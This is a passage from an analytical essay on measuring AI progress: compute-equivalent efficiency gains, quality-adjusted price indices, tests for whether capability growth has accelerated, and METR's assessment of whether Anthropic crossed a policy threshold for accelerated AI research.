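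Gundlach and colleagues make this point with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which activate only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, because it is always twice theirs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) concludes that researchers may have mistaken the growing advantage of one old invention for a steady flow of new ones.

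Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If A is already far above T, dividing capability by compute to estimate efficiency gives T, so measured efficiency grows exactly as fast as compute. If the developer stopped enlarging its training runs, the apparent progress in algorithms would stop too, and better algorithms wouldn't restart it.

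Evidence for scale dependence is strong for small models, but the size of the effect at the frontier is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. They also didn't test changes in data, which may have scale effects of their own.

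Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their compute budgets kept growing. This pattern might not hold if budgets stopped growing, since researchers would then have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, and might find them.

### The same idea in economics

Economists face a similar problem when they can rank outputs but not measure them. An input-based productivity index gives the factor by which a firm would have to increase its inputs to match this year's output using last year's methods. Suppose a furniture maker now needs eight hours to make a chair but would have needed twelve to make an equally good one with the old tools. Productivity has risen by a factor of 1.5, which can be calculated without assigning a number to the chair's quality.

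Money-metric utility applies the idea to consumers. Economists can observe which of two baskets of goods a person prefers, but well-being has no natural unit. They therefore choose reference prices and calculate the smallest budget that would make the person as well off as a given basket does. If one basket is worth $50,000 by this measure and another $60,000, the person prefers the second. These amounts stay the same however the person's satisfaction is numbered, as long as the numbering keeps the baskets in the same order.

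Both measures depend on a reference, as compute-equivalent gains do. With different reference prices, the same person with the same preferences might value the second basket at 10 percent more than the first instead of 20 percent. Economists often calculate an index from the old base and again from the new one, then take the geometric mean. For the mixture-of-experts models, averaging growth of 63 percent and zero this way would give about 28 percent a year, which describes neither comparison. An accountant would do better to report both figures and name the reference models.

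At the LLaMA families' average slope, a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 7 points on the published Epoch index, or half a year of recent progress. It doesn't make a model six times as capable, just as doubling someone's money-metric utility doesn't necessarily make them twice as happy.

### Old methods that cannot catch up

A compute-equivalent gain exists only if the old method could match the new one with enough compute. Suppose an old method scores 40 percent on a test and can never pass 80 percent. Each tenfold increase in compute halves its distance to that ceiling. A new method that scores 75 percent with the original amount of compute has a gain of 1,000. At 78.75 percent the gain is 100,000, and at 80 percent it is infinite. As the new method's score approaches the old one's ceiling, the measured gain grows without limit, even if the score rises by only a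 point or two.

Some abilities may be out of reach for current methods, however much compute they use. Ord doubts that a system with unlimited effective compute would excel at every intellectual task, since performance may level off where a computer can't check the answers. A method that made progress on those tasks would have no meaningful compute equivalent, although it might matter more than any of the gains that the estimates count.

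A combined index can hide differences in what models can do. If a new method makes a model slightly better at most tasks and able to do a few that were previously impossible, its average score may still match that of a larger model trained with the old method. The gain then looks ordinary, even though the larger model couldn't do those few tasks.

### Compute used after training

Reasoning models use more compute each time they respond, so training compute is only one of the inputs behind an answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, at a substantially higher cost per answer. If training compute is the only input in the account, all of that gain (2.3 in natural logs) counts as efficiency.

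Suppose a developer lets an existing model reason for ten times as long, and its score rises as much as it would have from tripling the training compute. The formula would show a threefold gain in training efficiency, although the developer hasn't trained anything. To avoid this, the accountant can compare models at the same compute per answer, or add run-time compute as an input with its own elasticity. Both approaches need data that developers seldom publish. Epoch AI says the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later stages of training is also mostly unknown, so existing estimates of progress don't fully capture improvements in those stages.

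Growth accounts measured in FLOP miss most of the value of some useful improvements. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the main calculations in a Transformer, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Other techniques make large training runs less likely to fail, which saves developers from starting again but barely changes the compute that a successful run needs.

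## Quality-adjusted prices

FlashAttention barely affects output measured in FLOP, but it makes answers cheaper to produce, and a measure based on prices can count that improvement. Economists who study fast-improving industries calculate the volume of output by dividing spending by the price of a service of constant quality. Spending and prices both have true zeros, so the growth rate of this volume is meaningful. However, the volume measures how much AI service the industry delivers, which can grow quickly while the best model stays the same.

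### Deflating by a constant quality

Suppose customers want a model that can pass a certain exam, and always buy the cheapest one that can. In the first year that model costs $10 per million tokens and they spend $100 million. In the second year a new model passes the exam for $2 per million tokens and they spend $150 million. Dividing spending by price gives 10 trillion tokens in the first year and 75 trillion in the second, so output rose 7.5-fold. In natural logarithms, output grew by 2.0, of which 0.4 came from higher spending and 1.6 from the lower price.

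A matched-model index compares each product only with itself, so if the old model is still on sale for $9, the index shows prices falling by just 10 percent, and output appears to grow 1.7-fold. Hedonic adjustment avoids this error by using a regression to estimate how price varies with quality, then comparing prices at equal quality.

The price of passing a given exam, like a compute-equivalent gain, stays the same under any monotone transformation of the scores, but someone still has to choose the exam and the pass mark.

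### The volume of US AI production

Korinek and McKelvey apply deflation to the whole US AI industry. They use data centres' electricity consumption to estimate how many hours AI chips ran, then multiply by hourly rental rates. This gives compute spending of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growth of over 140 percent a year. They assume that half the compute goes to inference (running models for users) and half to research and training, because companies don't publish the split.

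For inference, the price index tracks the cheapest model in each of several performance tiers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies. Within tiers, the price per token fell 35-fold a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of an answer fell only about 16-fold. Together with the rise in spending, this implies that inference output grew about 39-fold a year. In logarithms, the price index accounts for three-quarters of that growth, so an error in it matters more than an error in spending.

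For training, Korinek and McKelvey use the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithmic progress is nearly threefold a year. Training output then grows almost ninefold a year while compute triples. Subtracting the growth in compute just gives that estimate back, so the training half of the account provides no new evidence about algorithmic progress.

The combined growth figure for 2024 is 2,290 percent, the simple average of the percentages for inference and training. Growth accounting normally averages logarithmic growth rates instead, which gives about 1,750 percent and lowers the residual by 0.25. A Fisher index, which Korinek and McKelvey use for their broader measure of "AI GDP", gives the same result as the logarithmic average.

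### A price index built on estimated capability

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses hedonic adjustment with a capability number for each model. The numbers come from a latent-capability model similar to the one behind the Epoch index, fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. Zhu matched them with posted prices recovered from archived web pages and fitted the regression

ln(price) = α + βθ + δ_t + error

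Here θ is a model's capability, β is the rise in log price for each extra unit of capability, and δ_t is the general level of prices in month t. The fall in δ_t is the fall in price at constant capability. Zhu re-estimates the equation over successive 13-month windows because the premium for capability shrank during the period.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40 percent. The matched-model index fell by only 0.07. The average posted price rose by 0.07 a year, but the models on sale became more capable, and that improvement was worth 0.58 a year in the regression. Most of the decline came in months when new models entered, such as GPT-5 nano in September 2025. An earlier version of the paper, posted in August, gave a decline of 0.73. Zhu's revision drops the final month because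 that month's prices came from a different source.

The zero and unit of θ are arbitrary, but they don't affect this result. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, and each standard deviation was worth about 0.6 in log price, for a total of about 0.87. If Zhu had used a scale with ten points per standard deviation, capability would have risen by 14.6 points, each worth 0.06, for the same total. Adding 100 to every model's score would change only α.

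Dividing prices by a capability score doesn't have this advantage. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) divides token prices by the Epoch index and finds an annual decline of 38.5 percent, compared with 24.5 percent without the adjustment. The size of the adjustment depends on where the index places zero. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, dividing by the published index lowers the price by an extra 17 percent, compared with an extra 40 percent on the *Rosetta Stone* paper's original scale.

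Zhu's index depends on how far apart models are on the capability scale. Ten benchmarks link older and newer models on that scale, and six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because some developers had trained on the test questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998). But when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, removing them cut the estimated annual price decline from 0.89 to 0.38, because the estimated premium for each standard deviation of capability fell by half. Across three ways of handling measurement error, with and without the six benchmarks, the estimated decline ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. If this index were used in growth accounting, the residual would carry the same uncertainty.

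### Capabilities with no earlier price

Suppose no model can do a certain job in the first year, one can do it for $100 in the second, and another can do it for $10 in the third. A price index that starts when the service first goes on sale shows a tenfold gain between the second and third years, but no gain for the second year, when the capability appeared. Korinek and McKelvey's index works this way, since it adds a new performance tier only a month after the tier is introduced.

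Economists sometimes fill the gap by estimating the price at which nobody would have bought the product. Korinek and McKelvey mention a precedent, Jerry Hausman's 1999 calculation that leaving out mobile phones had overstated US telecommunications inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year. For AI, another possible starting price is the wage of a person who could do the job. If a person would have charged $1,000, the first model to do the job for $100 brought a tenfold gain. The wage doesn't help with work that no person could do.

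A hedonic regression can include a new model as soon as it is released, because it estimates what a model of that capability would have cost earlier. For a frontier model, however, this requires extrapolating beyond the capability of any model then on sale. Bontadini and colleagues also doubt that hedonic methods suit AI, since these methods work best when products improve gradually along a stable set of characteristics.

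### Margins and subsidies

Prices can also fall because sellers earn less. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, but only about threefold once it removes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Attributing the whole decline to better algorithms would greatly overstate algorithmic progress.

But lower margins don't necessarily distort measured output. Suppose a provider spends $100 million on compute and completes 20 million jobs each year. Competition forces it to cut its price from $10 a job to $5, so its revenue falls from $200 million to $100 million. Dividing revenue by price correctly gives 20 million jobs in both years. Dividing compute spending by price gives 10 million jobs and then 20 million, so output appears to double. A growing subsidy would cause the same error.

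This problem can affect Korinek and McKelvey's estimates because they combine compute spending with market prices. They assume stable margins, citing evidence that margins on inference are positive but modest, and acknowledge that their information is limited. However, their method captures free chatbots, which produce no revenue to deflate.

Zhu's index uses list prices, but large customers often get discounts that outsiders can't see, so the index may differ from what buyers paid. If discounts grew, dividing actual revenue by list prices would underestimate output growth.

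### How the performance level changes the rate

Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score and the benchmark. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. In natural logarithms, the annual decline ranges from 2.2 to 6.8, a spread large enough to outweigh almost anything else in a growth account.

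How fast prices fall depends partly on how long ago a model first reached a given performance level. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year overall, but the rate was 75-fold a year when a model had just reached a level for the first time and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up.

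Growth accountants therefore have to weight the price declines at different performance levels, ideally by what buyers spend on each level. If 90 percent of spending goes to older levels whose prices fall 4.7-fold a year and the rest goes to new ones whose prices fall 75-fold, the weighted decline is about sixfold a year. If the shares are reversed, it is about 57-fold.

The table applies several price estimates to the same inputs, which are Korinek and McKelvey's figures for growth in compute spending (0.9 in logarithms) and in physical compute (1.1). It assumes an elasticity of one, meaning that twice as much compute can serve twice as many requests. The price estimates cover different periods, so the table shows how sensitive the residual is to the choice of price estimate and doesn't describe any single year.

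| Price estimate | Yearly fall in log price | Output growth | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | 0.07 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Zhu, hedonic index | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 1.6 to 2.3 | 2.5 to 3.2 | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| Roodman and Bye | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Korinek and McKelvey, inference | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

Weighting may explain part of the gap between Zhu's hedonic index and the faster estimates. Zhu's main index weights obscure and popular models equally. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a related index fell by 1.94 a year without weights and by 3.07 when Zhu weighted models by the tokens they processed. Among models above the January 2025 median of capability, the lowest price in Zhu's data fell by just 0.46 a year, so following only the cheapest models doesn't close the gap.

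The measured price trend can also depend on the unit of service. Zhu's index prices tokens, but a customer who wants a finished answer also cares how many tokens it takes. If answers from the models in Zhu's data lengthened 2.2-fold a year, the trend Korinek and McKelvey use, the price of an answer would have risen by about 0.28 a year in logarithms even as tokens of constant quality became cheaper. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task directly but couldn't tell from the data whether it rose or fell. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months.

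### What buyers pay for

All these price indices use benchmark performance as a proxy for quality, but buyers may want something else. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on the organisation's own tasks. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it sets for its employees.

Some evidence suggests that buyers pay for what benchmarks measure. In Zhu's main estimates, a model one standard deviation more capable typically sold for about 75 percent more. But models that do well on benchmarks may also be more reliable or better known, and the regression can't separate these reasons for paying more.

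Many buyers also have no use for extra capability. If an older model already summarises emails well enough, a customer who switches to one that is much better at mathematics gets the same summaries. Under a benchmark-based deflator, the switch still counts as more output. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that people use overpowered models for simple tasks. As an upper bound, they calculate that US economic growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed through to final goods and services.

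Work that needs human checking gains less from cheaper AI. Suppose a job takes $1 of AI and $9 of a person's time to check the result. If the price of AI falls by 90 percent, the cost of the finished job falls by only 9 percent. An index of AI prices is still correct for the AI industry's output, but it greatly overstates the growth in finished jobs that a fixed budget can buy.

### Service output and the best model

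If developers stop releasing better models, but the price of using existing ones falls tenfold and spending doubles, AI service output grows 20-fold while frontier capability stays the same. Conversely, a company may train a much stronger model and keep it for internal use, which raises frontier capability but leaves the volume of services sold unchanged.

Prices and capability can also move differently when companies do release their models. Zhu's main index shows no fall in quality-adjusted prices from January to July 2026, although the estimate is imprecise. An output measure based on prices alone would therefore show no progress in this period, but during roughly the same months, Anthropic's best score on the Epoch index rose by 6 points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.

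The two kinds of output also require different inputs. Service output depends mainly on the chips that run models for users, and adding chips raises it roughly in proportion. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, because chips also improved in ways that operation counts don't measure. That gain lets the industry complete more jobs with existing models, but it doesn't enable those models to do harder jobs.

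## Tests for faster progress on different indices

To test whether frontier capability is growing faster than before, researchers have mostly used the Epoch index and the time horizon rather than prices, which show how much AI service the industry delivers. If inputs keep growing at the same pace, growth accounting assigns any speed-up entirely to the residual.

Showing that progress has sped up requires comparing a gap between weak models with a later gap between strong ones, so a point on the scale has to represent the same amount of improvement at both levels. Ranking two models doesn't require this, because it depends only on which one is better.

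Suppose an index rises by 0.7 units in two years and by 1.4 in the next two, so the pace doubles. If the index's zero is set 0.7 units below the starting model, the readings are 0.7, 1.4 and 2.8. The logarithm then rises by 0.69 in each period, and the acceleration disappears. Taking an exponential turns steady gains into accelerating ones.

An analyst can make any rising series linear by rescaling it. For example, if each model's score is the date when the frontier first reached that model's level, the frontier advances by exactly one year per year, no matter how quickly developers improve their models.

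However, a smooth relabelling can't remove a sudden break. Models released just before and just after the break are at almost the same level, so the relabelling multiplies both slopes by the same factor. In the example, the growth rate of the index would fall from 0.50 to 0.25 a year over the first two years, jump back to 0.50 at the break, and fall to 0.25 again. With only a few dozen noisy scores, it would be hard to tell this pattern from steady growth in a straight line.

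### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures for acceleration: the Epoch index, METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index built from the second version of WeirdML.

The study fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five steepened continuously. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

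A flexible curve can always fit past data well, so the study judged the curves by how well they predicted scores left out of the fit. For the Epoch index, it fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and predicted later scores, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main criterion was the prediction error over the following six months.

Release schedules can also distort the result, since a company that releases many small upgrades may seem to progress faster. The study therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one that used only the main numbered models from three companies and one that filled in a value for every day. Its broad conclusions were the same each time.

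Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level than the earlier trend implied and improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the results don't establish an exact growth rate.

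The label "reasoning" covers three changes that arrived within a few months of one another: models began to write out their reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models used more compute for each answer. If a growth account counts only pretraining compute, the residual will include the effects of all three.

WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed a change. The other three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their efforts.

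Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting the curves but left the three indices in points, which affects what counts as acceleration. If the horizon doubles every seven months, its logarithm rises in a straight line, while the number of minutes gained per year more than triples each year. A test on minutes would therefore have found acceleration even if the doubling time had stayed constant since 2019. The study's exponential curve for the logged horizon means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

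Both choices suit growth accounting if the Epoch index is already a logarithm of capability. Predicting held-out scores can't confirm that assumption, because it only shows which curve predicts best on a scale already chosen.

### A breakpoint and its false alarms

In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had already looked for a break in the trend, using the original version of the index. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of frontier models and chose the meeting point that best fit the data, which was April 2024. The frontier gained 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 per year after it. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2 that the paper had set for detecting an acceleration.

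The residual grew by a larger factor than the slope did. If compute contributed 0.25 units a year throughout, as the paper's other estimates imply, the residual rose from 0.10 to 0.44, more than fourfold. A modest error in either slope would change that factor considerably. If the earlier slope were 0.40 instead of 0.352, the residual would have risen less than threefold.

The paper tested the method's reliability on simulated data in which model capability suddenly began to grow two, four or eight times as fast, while benchmarks became harder at a steady rate. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration had little effect on detection time.

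The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated models improved at a constant pace, it reported an acceleration in 38 percent of cases on average, and in 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the series. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 50 percent probability to about 72 percent. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

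Time horizons provide some support for a break in 2024. Kwa and colleagues found signs that the doubling time fell from seven months to four that year, which means the logarithm of the time horizon grew 1.75 times as fast. However, the break in the index came several months before the first reasoning models. The break may be misdated, or something besides reasoning may have contributed to it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

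METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI.

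The main public evidence for faster progress comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which METR could also calculate for unreleased models. After October 2025, AECI grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

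A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running page of notes, suggests another explanation. On the ordinary Epoch index, each company's pace roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. If so, the industry's pace before October 2025 already included OpenAI's acceleration, which would make the later change look smaller. The commenter asks whether Anthropic's acceleration was simply a delayed benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, rather than the result of AI helping with research.

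The estimate also depends on whether Anthropic's progress changed pace, which would raise the residual every year, or made a single jump, which would raise it for only one year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview. Including the unreleased models makes a single jump much less plausible and raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

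A jump and a faster pace could also have occurred together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's chart with different groups of models and trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay concluded that the pace was probably about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached roughly twice the old pace.

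### Separating compute from better methods

Faster growth in training compute could have produced the same change in AECI without any improvement in research productivity. METR had data on compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it could compare compute growth before and after the change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that compute's contribution to progress had not grown enough to explain the acceleration. In a growth account, the rest of the acceleration belongs to research labour or the residual.

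METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but said other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. Hiring may be one of these factors. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. An account with compute as its only input would leave the effect of hiring in the residual, and adding research staff as an input would remove it.

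Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that might speed up its competitors. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, its analysis of possible bottlenecks, and the name of a non-AI factor that one Anthropic researcher considered the best explanation. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

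The redactions matter more for the explanation of the 1.9 estimate than for the estimate itself. Readers can see the AECI chart and dispute the trend lines, as dprkay did, but they have to rely on METR's judgement about what caused the change.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the rate of capability growth implies a much larger increase in research productivity. If compute's contribution stays the same, all the extra growth has to come from better methods, which Cotra estimates would need to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If the pace of improvement is proportional to the square root of both labour and experimental compute, and experimental compute is fixed, a 2.5-fold increase in that pace requires about a sixfold increase in effective labour.

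The table applies this reasoning to METR's range of ratios. It assumes that AECI had been rising by 15 points a year and that compute contributed 6 of those points. Both figures are rough, chosen to match the recent slope of about 29 points a year on METR's chart and the compute slope from the LLaMA models.

| New pace divided by old pace | Points a year | Residual | Residual divided by old residual | Labour multiplier |
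|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1.9 | 28.5 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 2.9 | 43.5 | 37.5 | 4.2 | 17 |

The highest pace in the table is less than three times the lowest, but the labour multiplier ranges from 1.4 to 17. Cotra raises the estimate further, to perhaps tenfold, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally reported, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since a different ratio would have produced a very different estimate.

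In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project took METR's estimate to mean that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. All the forecasters now think that an AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The 1.7 figure is based on the same comparison of index points as METR's 1.9, so it also depends on the assumption that points gained by recent models are worth the same as points gained by earlier ones.

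### A policy threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI's contribution must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

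The threshold is a ratio of two rates, so whether a company crosses it depends on the scale used to measure progress. If the time horizon of a company's models doubles every seven months and progress is measured in hours, the number of hours gained per month also doubles every seven months. The company would keep crossing the threshold without any change in its research. If progress is measured in accuracy on a nearly saturated benchmark, the pace can't double for long because few percentage points remain. On AECI, the threshold has a clear interpretation only if a point represents the same amount of progress at every level.

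The choice of baseline also matters. OpenAI's pace appears to have doubled in 2024 because of reasoning models. If that period counted as its fastest sustained rate, OpenAI would need to double its pace again to cross the threshold, while a company that adopted the same methods later might cross it on its first doubling. The condition about causes should prevent this, but applying it requires separating the effect of AI assistance from that of reinforcement learning.

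Anthropic's measurements came very close to the threshold in the summer of 2026. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its public risk report in August said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

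On an index that used to rise by 15 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is less than half a point a year, while the uncertainty in a single model's score is several points. Adding a benchmark, dropping an early model or changing the treatment of perfect scores could therefore determine whether a company crosses the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

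In November, Cotra used METR's assessment to argue that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it might cross it imminently, and in an amended filing on November 10 it said it had. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Expected progress can satisfy the policy, so a forecast on a particular index can be enough to meet the threshold.

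### Whether sharper benchmarks bent the line

The acceleration measured in 2024 could also come from a change in benchmarks rather than faster growth in underlying capability. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning came out at about the same time as reasoning models. If the new benchmarks separate models more sharply than the old ones, and the statistical model doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress will appear to speed up when the frontier moves to the new ones.

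Unlike a smooth relabelling, this kind of distortion can produce a sudden break. If a ruler were made by joining two pieces whose centimetres differed in length, an object growing at a steady rate would seem to change pace at the join.

METR's time horizons and the steeper slopes of benchmarks released since 2024 are both consistent with this explanation. About a quarter of the tasks in METR's older suite were single software actions that take a person a few seconds, and most of the rest were longer jobs from a separate collection. The share of tasks that frontier models solved began to rise faster at around 25 percent, which is roughly the short tasks' share of the suite. Kwa and colleagues also found a steeper trend when they used only the longer collection.

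Longer tasks could separate models more sharply because they require many successful steps. If a task takes ten independent steps and a model's success rate on each step rises from 90 to 95 percent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 35 to 60 percent. The log-odds of completing the task rise 1.4 times as much as the log-odds of completing one step. For a weaker model that improves from 70 to 80 percent per step, the factor is 2.6. The effect is large enough to produce a bend of the size researchers found, although real tasks rarely consist of equally hard, independent steps.

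If this explanation is right, the Epoch index and the time horizon are not independent evidence of acceleration. Both measures moved from simple tests to multi-step tests at about the time developers began training models for multi-step reasoning. The mathematics index also combines easier and harder benchmarks. WeirdML uses one set of tasks throughout and showed no acceleration, as we would expect under this explanation, but it has so little early data that this is weak support.

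Steeper benchmark slopes are ambiguous evidence too, because a correct fit could also show them if capability had really accelerated. dprkay also suggests that the index could be biased in the opposite direction, rising in a straight line even when capability is accelerating, because designers aim new tests at current models.

The timing of each company's bend provides a better test. If the index bends at a certain level of capability, every company's trend should bend when its models reach that level. OpenAI's trend bent in 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to OpenAI's o1 on the index by early 2025, but nostalgebraist finds no bend in Anthropic's trend until late that year. This is evidence against a bend at a fixed level of capability. It doesn't rule out a change in what the index measures, because a shift toward reasoning tests would benefit each company only when it began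 to train heavily for them.

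## What survives a change of scale

Tests for acceleration compare the sizes of two gaps between models, and the result can depend on the scale. On the original *Rosetta Stone* index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.7 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Lewis notes in the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that it was about 30 times as large when measured in hours of task horizon. Many users thought the step to GPT-5 was the smaller of the two.

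The three models are in the same order on both scales because a monotone transformation preserves order. It also preserves which of two gaps is larger when one lies inside the other. If one model improves from 120 to 150 and another from 130 to 140, the first made the larger gain on every such scale. If neither gap contains the other, a monotone transformation can make either one larger.

Lags in time also survive a change of scale. A developer that reaches a level in September that its rival reached in March is six months behind, whatever number that level has. If the lag is growing on one scale, it is growing on all of them, though the gap in points may grow on one scale and shrink on another. The ordinary productivity residual doesn't survive unless the accountant converts it into compute-equivalent units.

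### The measures side by side

The table lists the unit behind each measure and how its numbers can be changed without losing information. The answers in the middle columns apply to the quantity in the second column, which may not be capability. Acceleration means a rising growth rate or, for measures in points, a rising number of points gained per year.

| Measure | Natural unit | What one may rescale | Is percentage growth meaningful? | Are yearly differences? | Is acceleration? | Main failure |
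|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Share of a test's tasks | Nothing, as a share; anything that keeps the order, as a sign of capability | Yes, for the share | Yes, for the share | Yes, but the ceiling forces a slowdown | Gains must shrink near 100 percent |
| Logit of accuracy | Log-odds of solving a task | The base of the logarithm | No, but growth of the odds is | Yes | Yes, for the odds on that test | Noise and faulty questions count most near the ends |
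| Combined indices | None | The zero and the size of a point | No | Only if the assumed curve is right | Only if the assumed curve is right | The curve and the choice of tests set the spacing |
| Pretraining loss above its floor | Nats or bits | The unit | Yes, if the floor is right | Yes | Only with a reliable floor | The floor is uncertain, and later training doesn't show |
| Elo ratings | Odds of winning | The zero and the size of a point | No for points, yes for the odds | Yes | Yes, with the same voters, prompts and opponents | Winning votes differs from doing work |
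| Task-horizon length | Hours of human work | The unit of time | Yes | Yes | Yes, but hours and doublings can disagree | Doublings may not be equally hard |
| Compute-equivalent units | FLOP | The underlying score, in any way that keeps the order | Yes | Yes | Yes, against one reference method | Small errors in the slope have large effects |
| Quality-adjusted prices | Dollars for a constant-quality service | The currency and base year | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the volume of service | New capabilities have no earlier price |

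Accuracy, its logit and the combined indices have no unit outside the tests themselves. Researchers who study schoolchildren's test scores have the same problem and have measured how much it matters.

### A school gap that grows or shrinks

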